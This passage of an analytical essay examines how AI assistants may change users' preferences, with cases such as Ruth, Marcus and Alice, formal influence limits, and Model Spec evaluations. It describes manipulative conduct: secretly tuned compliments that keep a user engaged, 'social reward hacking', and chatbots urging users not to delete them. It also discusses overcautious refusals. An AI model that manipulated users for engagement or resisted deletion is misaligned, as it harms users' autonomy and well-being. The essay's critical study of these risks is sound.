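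Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* challenges Dworkin's claim that patients like Margo have lost the capacity for autonomy. According to the Encyclopedia, Dworkin takes that capacity to combine the ability to value things and to act on those values. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care deeply about her family when she is too confused to arrange a visit from her daughter. Jaworska thinks that caring is enough for the capacity for autonomy, since other people can arrange the visit. She also thinks the woman's present values should prevail over her old wish not to live with dementia.

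Jaworska's view is more convincing for such patients, because a value is still a person's own even if they need help to act on it. It is less helpful for Margo, since it may be impossible to tell whether she values anything or only enjoys it.

Neither view gives Alice's or Ruth's earlier self much authority. Even Dworkin let the earlier self prevail only after a general loss of autonomy, not when someone merely struggled with one complicated decision. It would be absurd to treat Ruth like someone with severe dementia, even if her fondness for the assistant arguably isn't her own because the assistant instilled it.

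Nor can anyone plausibly claim that six months of compliments turned Ruth into a different person. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025), in *The Negative Dimension*, explain that on Derek Parfit's influential account, a person survives as long as at least half the usual number of psychological connections, such as memories, beliefs and desires, carry over from each day to the next. They doubt that even brain stimulation to make offenders less aggressive would reduce the connections below that level.

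### Binding oneself in advance

In psychiatry, someone with bipolar disorder can use a self-binding directive, written while well, to ask doctors to treat them in a future manic episode even if they refuse at the time. It is also called a "Ulysses contract", after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. *Why have I not been told about this?* (2019), a survey of people with bipolar disorder, explains the appeal. People may look back on an episode as something that didn't come from their true self, and during it they may do things they would never consider when well.

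Enforcing such a directive is demanding because it can mean treating someone by force while they object. Meier and D'Sa note that in England and Wales an earlier decision can't bind a patient who is still competent. A directive there could therefore take effect only once the person had lost the capacity to decide. To be fair, it would have to be signed while the person was competent and specify which signs should trigger it and which treatments they accept. Someone else would have to confirm that the signs had appeared. The person would also need to be free to cancel it whenever they were well. Otherwise, they would have handed over control of their life indefinitely.

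Dutch law has allowed self-binding directives since 2008, but a court must still authorize the compulsory treatment. In a British survey published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021, 82% of the 565 people with bipolar disorder who commented on self-binding supported it, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were ill. But these people chose to take part, and their support doesn't show how well the directives work in a crisis.

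Alice's instruction to refuse her unhealthy food is a small Ulysses contract, but she isn't ill when she breaks it. Hunger doesn't make her incompetent, so by the medical rule the assistant should order the burger. But that rule may be too strict for her case. It protects patients from forced treatment, while an assistant that refuses to place an order only makes her do it herself. Many casinos let gamblers ban themselves for a fixed period, and few people are outraged when casinos enforce the ban. A competent person can reasonably ask for an obstacle even where they couldn't authorize force.

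### From the clinic to the assistant

When they can, doctors ask patients to decide while in a state that the treatment didn't produce. Nobody can do this properly for Ruth. Switching off a brain stimulator usually takes effect within a few hours, but if the company removed the compliments tonight, she would still have six months of memories and might miss them badly. An answer she gave in the first week could reflect that loss more than her considered view. Meier and D'Sa consider their method impracticable for treatments whose effects wear off slowly, and an attachment that formed over months seems likely to fade slowly too.

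The closest substitute is to ask people about their preferences early. If Ruth had written down at the start what she wanted from an assistant and what she would hate to lose, as Merner's patients did, she could compare her present life with those answers. The assistant couldn't have influenced them, though they wouldn't automatically be right.

Doctors also seek consent before the change. Meier and D'Sa say doctors should warn patients about possible effects on their decisions before the implant, and again whenever the device might affect a later choice about treatment. Doctors know when to give the first warning because the operation has a date, but no comparable event preceded Ruth's change. The second warning would be even harder to apply to her, because almost any conversation with her assistant might affect her next decision. A company could also give few specifics, since hardly anyone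 has studied how assistants affect people's lasting preferences.

Being able to switch off a treatment is of limited use if its effects can persist or if it can make the patient not want to switch it off. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, distinguishes changes that are merely temporary from those that people can reverse when they choose. A cold is temporary, but nobody can decide when it ends. People can reverse most effects of deep brain stimulation when they choose, but not all. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a patient whose mania continued after doctors turned his device off. He had earlier refused to come back for an adjustment, and doctors were able to assess him only after the police caught him driving dangerously.

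In one way, Ruth has more control than he did. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, point out that patients depend on their doctors to adjust a stimulator, whereas they can stop taking a drug or ignore a therapist at any time. Ruth can stop the app's influence by closing it, but that doesn't undo the effects it has already had, and she has no reason to close it while she is content. Reversibility also can't make an influence acceptable by itself, since the housemate with the magnets would still have done wrong if the effect had worn off by morning.

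Another safeguard is to have someone who doesn't benefit from the change judge whether it is acceptable. Nothing in the 2004 case suggests that the man's doctors stood to gain from either choice, and several of the studies asked relatives as well as patients. Medicine doesn't always meet this standard, since device makers have a stake in favorable results. But the company behind Ruth's assistant trains it, keeps the records, decides what counts as a satisfied user and earns more if she stays. This safeguard is easier to apply to assistants than the others are, because it doesn't require an off switch or a known start date for the change.

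The biggest difference is that doctors usually have a diagnosis. A diagnosis of mania gives them a reason to discount what a patient says, whether or not they like the patient's choices. Neither loneliness nor enjoying burgers is an illness. A company or regulator that called Ruth's attachment a disorder in order to overrule her would be claiming medical authority without the evidence a diagnosis requires.

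### Could the terms of service waive the right?

The right to mental integrity covers only interference without consent, so a company might try to get consent from all its users at once by stating in its terms of service that the assistant may influence their preferences.

There is a case for letting consent cover changes in a person's preferences. Adults may accept risks to their minds, and it would be patronizing to tell Ruth that she can't. Consent also doesn't have to anticipate every effect. Mr. B. can hardly have been warned that he would come to love Johnny Cash's music, yet his consent to the operation seems to cover that change, because he knew that doctors were going to stimulate his brain and why.

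But that consent covered an unplanned side effect of a treatment whose purpose his doctors had honestly explained. If a record company had paid them to secretly choose a setting that made him like Cash, his signature wouldn't have excused it. A general clause about "personalized experiences" doesn't excuse the coffee campaign aimed at Tom either. Tom could agree to suggestions he knew were sponsored, but he can't agree to a campaign that depends on his not knowing about it.

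People must also be able to withdraw their consent. Meier and D'Sa argue that doctors should warn patients if long use of a stimulator might make its effects permanent, because consent normally implies that one can take it back. A user can delete an account but may have no way to undo what the assistant has already changed. Asking for consent again later doesn't fully solve this. Pugh and colleagues warn that patients who decide whether to continue stimulation while receiving it may be influenced by the changes it has caused. Ruth could be influenced in the same way when she accepts the updated terms at the end of a pleasant evening.

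A specific waiver can still be valid. Someone who asks an assistant to nag them about exercise, or to flatter them before a job interview, knows what they are asking for and can tell it to stop. A general waiver in the terms of service provides neither that knowledge nor that control, and most people will not have read it. It could reasonably cover the small, unplanned effects of using any assistant, but it shouldn't protect a company that tuned its assistant's compliments to keep Ruth talking and didn't tell her.

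## What would respect for mental integrity require of an assistant?

Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant stopped relying on its terms of service and sincerely tried to respect her mental integrity. It would have to stop secretly tailoring the assistant's compliments to keep her talking. But it would still have to decide what the assistant should do when she opens the app tonight. The assistant could chat for two hours, chat for twenty minutes or suggest that she ring her sister. Her right to mental integrity doesn't determine which it should do, because none of these has to involve interfering with her mind without her consent.

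A right to mental integrity limits how an assistant may change people, but it doesn't give the assistant a goal. An assistant that refused every request would never violate the right, but it would be useless. Developers also need a view about which of a person's preferences to serve. People who disagree about that can still agree on the limit. For example, they can object to the hidden tuning whether they side with the Ruth of six months ago or the Ruth of today.

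A limit also rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist however far ahead the system plans, while a penalty may not. Suppose developers subtracted 1,000 points from the system's score for changing him. With the scores used earlier, changing him would still give a higher total score after 14 steps, because the changed Bob is worth 90 more points per step than the original. A limit can have exceptions for emergencies, such as preventing a suicide, but Bob's later enjoyment isn't one.

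### Five limits on change

*Constructive Alignment* states this idea mathematically. Kanwal and Tran define the system's goal as the person's true well-being over the whole period of use, which the system can only estimate. They also restrict the policies it may use to pursue that goal.

Three of their five limits are fairly easy to state. The system shouldn't deepen conflicts between a person's immediate wants and longer-term commitments, as when someone works such long hours to support a family that the family suffers. It shouldn't, on average, increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences (moral disagreements don't count as errors). The less certain it is about what someone wants, the more it should keep that person's options open.

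The fourth limit is reflective endorsement. In symbols,

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ is everything that happened over the period, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person then is with how things went, which must not exceed a tolerance, ε_refl. Whether the assistant passes this test depends on when the period ends. Ben was miserable for a month after seeing the figures for his restaurant, so his assistant might fail it after two weeks and pass after a year.

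The fifth limit concerns the amount of influence. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with their expected preferences under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

The function d measures the distance between the two at time t. Kanwal and Tran require the sum of these distances over the whole period to stay within a budget, B, and each distance to stay below a maximum, δ_max.

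Suppose Ruth rates her preference for the assistant over her sister from 0 to 100. Without the tuned compliments her rating would stay at 20, and with them it rises by one point a week for 26 weeks. The weekly gap between the two ratings grows from 1 to 26, and the gaps add up to 351. If the maximum allowed gap is 10, the assistant exceeds it in week 11.

Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to control the speed of change, but the formula doesn't do that. An assistant that moved Ruth by ten points in the first week and then held her there would pass, while the one that moved her by a single point each week fails. A speed limit would have to compare each week's gap with the previous week's. The budget also has a problem with lasting changes. If Ruth stopped changing after week 26, the gap would still use up 26 points of the budget every week. Even a good change, such as a pupil's lifelong love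 of chemistry, would therefore use up a very large amount of it.

Much therefore depends on the baseline. Honest figures might cut Ben's enthusiasm for his restaurant by 70 points in one evening, which would break almost any limit if the baseline were no advice. If the baseline were a competent accountant, who would have shown him the same figures, the gap would be close to zero. Kanwal and Tran allow this kind of choice and suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education. But a company could also choose a typical companion app as the baseline for Ruth's assistant and then report that the assistant had hardly influenced her, so somebody other than the company should choose the baseline.

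One clear advantage of measuring influence against a baseline is that keeping someone the same can count as influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models an assistant that gradually learns a person's values and pulls the person towards what it has learned. Suppose Alice's values are shifting by one point a month, and each month the assistant closes a tenth of the gap between its picture of her and her current values. Its picture will settle ten points behind her. If it also pulls her back by 5% of that gap each month, her own experience has to push her 1.5 points for her to move one. Equations like these can't show that real assistants do this, but they do show how an assistant could hold people back by faithfully serving what they used to value, without anyone intending it.

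### Approval that the assistant produced

The contented Alice's assistant soothed her into giving up her diet. By her final preferences, she is completely satisfied with the outcome, so the assistant passes the endorsement test perfectly. An assistant may pass this test more easily the more thoroughly it changes someone.

Kanwal and Tran don't answer this objection directly. They say they judge from a single final moment for simplicity, and that one could instead require endorsement over a window of time or count regret along the way. A window helps only if it includes the period before the influence took hold. The original Alice can then object, but so can anyone who was at first reluctant about a change they later had good reason to welcome.

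A better reply is that a policy has to satisfy every limit. Alice's disapproval can count against the assistant, but her approval can't excuse it for misleading her about her heart or changing her too much. This greatly reduces the problem, but her protection then depends mostly on the limits on influence and false belief, and Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the influence budget open. An assistant that told Alice nothing false and stayed within a generous budget could still influence her into giving the approval it needs.

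The formulas also have no term for consent. They treat a change that someone asked for the same as one that a company imposed in secret, though only the second violates a right to mental integrity. Adding a term for consent would improve them substantially, provided that it counted only consent given before the influence began.

### When the assistant is a companion

Limits of this kind offer little guidance on what a good long-term relationship with an assistant would look like. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) address that question in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, a conceptual paper separate from the month-long trial of warm and cold assistants. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with a person's goals while accounting for how the system and the person influence each other.

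Kirk and colleagues call the main danger "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its developers didn't want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. In social reward hacking, an assistant uses social and emotional cues to get longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings, harming the person's long-term well-being. Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because there is no attacker to look for. Attachment can also make a system hard to switch off. Some Replika chatbots have urged users not to delete the app, and users of companion apps have reported distress even during routine maintenance.

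Kirk and colleagues organize the choices an assistant faces around three psychological needs. For competence, the conflict is between helping people now and letting them develop their own abilities. For autonomy, it is between giving useful guidance and keeping people's choices their own. For relatedness, it is between the comfort of an AI companion and ties with other people. They suggest that an assistant could deliberately make some help harder to get so that people keep their skills, and could use evidence and sound argument to help people who want to change.

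This goes further than mental integrity requires. A company could respect Ruth's right by ending the hidden tuning and still let her talk for as long as she liked. An assistant designed around her need for other people might also encourage her to see her sister. That may well be good for her, but it relies on a theory of what is good for people that Ruth may not share. Kirk and colleagues mostly pose these conflicts as dilemmas and don't say how to weigh one need against another.

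### What developers tell their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The rules now follow five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

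The new text of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the difference between what people want now and what they might want later. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the example of someone who might regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this and help the person reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI thus rejects both an assistant that simply pleases people in the moment and one that follows what an ideal version of them would want.

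In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) commits to not allowing its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that these "red lines" are unchanged. They are firm but general, and it isn't obvious whether eight months of cheerful remarks about coffee would cross them. A company that builds a product on the model can also give it instructions that outrank the user's. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases.

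Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, and people's reliance on Claude is acceptable where they would endorse it on reflection. The standard for influence is close to Ratoff's account of mental autonomy. The standard for reliance has the same weakness as Kanwal and Tran's endorsement test, since Ruth might sincerely endorse her evenings with an assistant that had taught her to want them.

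Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured compliance using 596 short conversations that each test one clause of an earlier version of the Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded all the answers, including its own, using rubrics that researchers had checked.

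Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are simple and their mix doesn't match real use. There are also fewer than three prompts for each of the 225 points tested. For mental integrity, the main limitation is that the test covers only single short conversations. Every compliment Ruth received could pass such a test, because the problem developed over six months.

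### A gambler asks for tips

In January, Marcus asks his assistant to help him quit gambling. It helps him block betting sites and plan his weekends. In March, he asks it for tips on Saturday's football matches. Nobody has manipulated him, and he doesn't mention his earlier request.

| Rule | What the assistant would probably do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest request | Give him tips | Ignores the help he asked for |
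| Follow the earliest request | Refuse | He may have changed his mind for good |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Mention January, help him think, then leave the choice to him | A reminder may not be enough against a craving |
| Inner coherence | Avoid feeding the conflict between his craving and his plan | Assumes the plan is still his |
| Endorsement at the end | Depends on when the period ends, and on whether he wins | Luck can decide the answer |
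| Bounded influence | Leave him roughly as he would have been without it | Without it, he might still be gambling |
| Options kept open | Help him avoid losses that would limit his future choices | Refusal also removes an option |
| Socioaffective alignment | Support his longer-term aim with honest argument, if he still wants that | He may say he doesn't |

The Model Spec row combines two versions. Under the 2025 text, a later request supersedes an earlier one from the same person. But if it is unclear whether the subject has changed, the model should assume that the earlier context still matters where that is plausible, using the time between messages as one clue. Mowshowitz describes this order of authority as fundamentally unchanged.

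Bounded influence does worst here. If Marcus would have gone on gambling without the assistant, then helping him quit departs far from the baseline, and the limit discourages the help he asked for. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention isn't adequate for cases such as addiction, where intervention may be needed to preserve a person's agency. Consent would solve much of the problem, because Marcus asked for this influence in January.

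The right to mental integrity allows an assistant either to give betting tips to a user who asks for them or to refuse. Giving him tips he asked for doesn't interfere with his mind, and if the assistant refuses, he is free to look elsewhere. But the right forbids the assistant to frighten him with an invented story about a gambler who lost his home. It also forbids a betting company to pay for the assistant to mention football whenever his messages suggest he is feeling low.

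The assistant can also correct a belief without deciding which version of Marcus to defer to. If a bookmaker pays £19 in total on a £10 bet that has an even chance of winning, Marcus will lose an average of 50 pence per bet. Tips help only if they are good enough to overcome that margin, and most tipsters can't show that theirs are. Marcus may still want to bet because he enjoys it or has a craving, but he won't be relying on a mistake about the odds.

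The sensible response is to remind him of what he said in January, show him the arithmetic and ask whether he still wants to quit. If he says no, the case for refusing depends on what he asked for in January. A request for help with quitting gives the assistant less reason to refuse than an instruction to withhold tips for six months even if he begs. The assistant could have asked him then which of these he wanted, and for how long. Asking wouldn't settle what to do with someone who never gave an instruction, but in many cases the assistant wouldn't have to guess.

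### What protection could cost

Caution about influence can easily turn into distrust of users. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* argues that institutions now tend to presume that people who form close ties with AI systems are confused, without showing that they are. If these people disagree, that can look like another symptom of confusion. The paper says that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, and that others treated their protests as evidence of dependency instead of listening to what they had lost.

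The burden falls most heavily on people whose ways of thinking or socializing are unusual, including many neurodivergent people, and on those in crisis. Some of them may have nobody to talk to except an AI. The paper draws a comparison with addictive medicines. Most patients who take them don't become dependent, and doctors screen individuals instead of presuming that everyone is compromised.

This argument is strong against rules that cap how long adults may talk with an assistant, but much weaker against a ban on hidden tuning. Ruth is the best judge of whether she enjoys her evenings, but she can't know from experience what she would have wanted without the compliments, which she didn't know were being tailored to her.

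Another drawback is that assistants might refuse to give help that people want. A writer may ask an assistant to argue her out of a plot she loves, and if developers treated every strong influence as suspect, the assistant would turn her away. Marcus could also get too little help if an assistant became so wary of steering him that it would only give him a helpline number.

A limit on how much an assistant may change people would class large beneficial changes as dangers. The greatest loss might be in teaching and therapy, which often aim to change what people care about. A good teacher changes some pupils' interests, and people often go to therapy because they want to stop wanting something. Even without such an aim, a short conversation can do good by changing someone a great deal, as it did in the experiments on conspiracy theories.

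The best way to reduce this drawback is to regulate how an assistant changes people's preferences more strictly than how much it changes them. Large changes should be acceptable when they come from accurate reasons that the person can examine, or from a technique the person knowingly asked for. Influence that is hidden or exploits a weakness should be held to much smaller changes. Kanwal and Tran add that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool that converts recipes to metric units needs far less scrutiny than a companion that remembers every conversation.

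### What an auditor could measure

An auditor could start with the company's records of how it trained and tested the assistant. These should show whether the company rewarded long sessions or frequent returns, and whether it kept any version because users came back more often. The auditor could also compare what the company told users with what it told its engineers. None of this requires access to anyone's mind, and it would probably be enough to expose the hidden tuning in Ruth's case.

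The company could measure the effect on users with a long randomized trial in which one group uses a version without the feature being tested. The difference between the two groups' average stated preferences estimates the gap in Kanwal and Tran's formula. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial with about 1,100 people in each group, which is small for a company with millions of users, would have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference.

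The auditor should check the spread of users' answers as well as the averages. If a feature made half its users much fonder of the assistant and the other half equally less fond, the spread would change but the averages wouldn't. The formula compares expected preferences, so it would show no influence.

Factual beliefs are easier to score than preferences. The Brier score, a standard method, squares the difference between a person's forecast and what happened. If Marcus thinks there is a 70% chance that a set of tips will make money this season and it doesn't, his score is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If an honest conversation had lowered his forecast to 10%, the score would have been 0.01. Averaged over many users and questions, these scores would show whether an assistant leaves people better or worse informed about the things that guide their choices.

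An auditor could test endorsement by describing the assistant's methods and typical effects to both new and current users and asking whether they would accept them. Including new users keeps the test from relying only on people the assistant has already changed. If current users approve and new users object, the approval may be a product of the influence, or it may reflect something people learn only by using the assistant. The auditor would have to ask users for their reasons.

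Finally, the auditor could have some simulated users with months of history make requests that conflict with their earlier ones, as Marcus did, and have others try to cancel. An assistant that pleads with people to stay, or becomes warmer whenever they mention leaving, would be fairly easy to catch. These tests wouldn't measure the assistant's effect on people, though, because simulated users can't become attached.

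No measurement can determine how much change is too much. An auditor might find that a feature raises people's preference for the assistant over their friends by three points in a year. That could be a trivial side effect or a serious wrong, depending on how the feature works, whether people agreed to it and how much the change matters in their lives.
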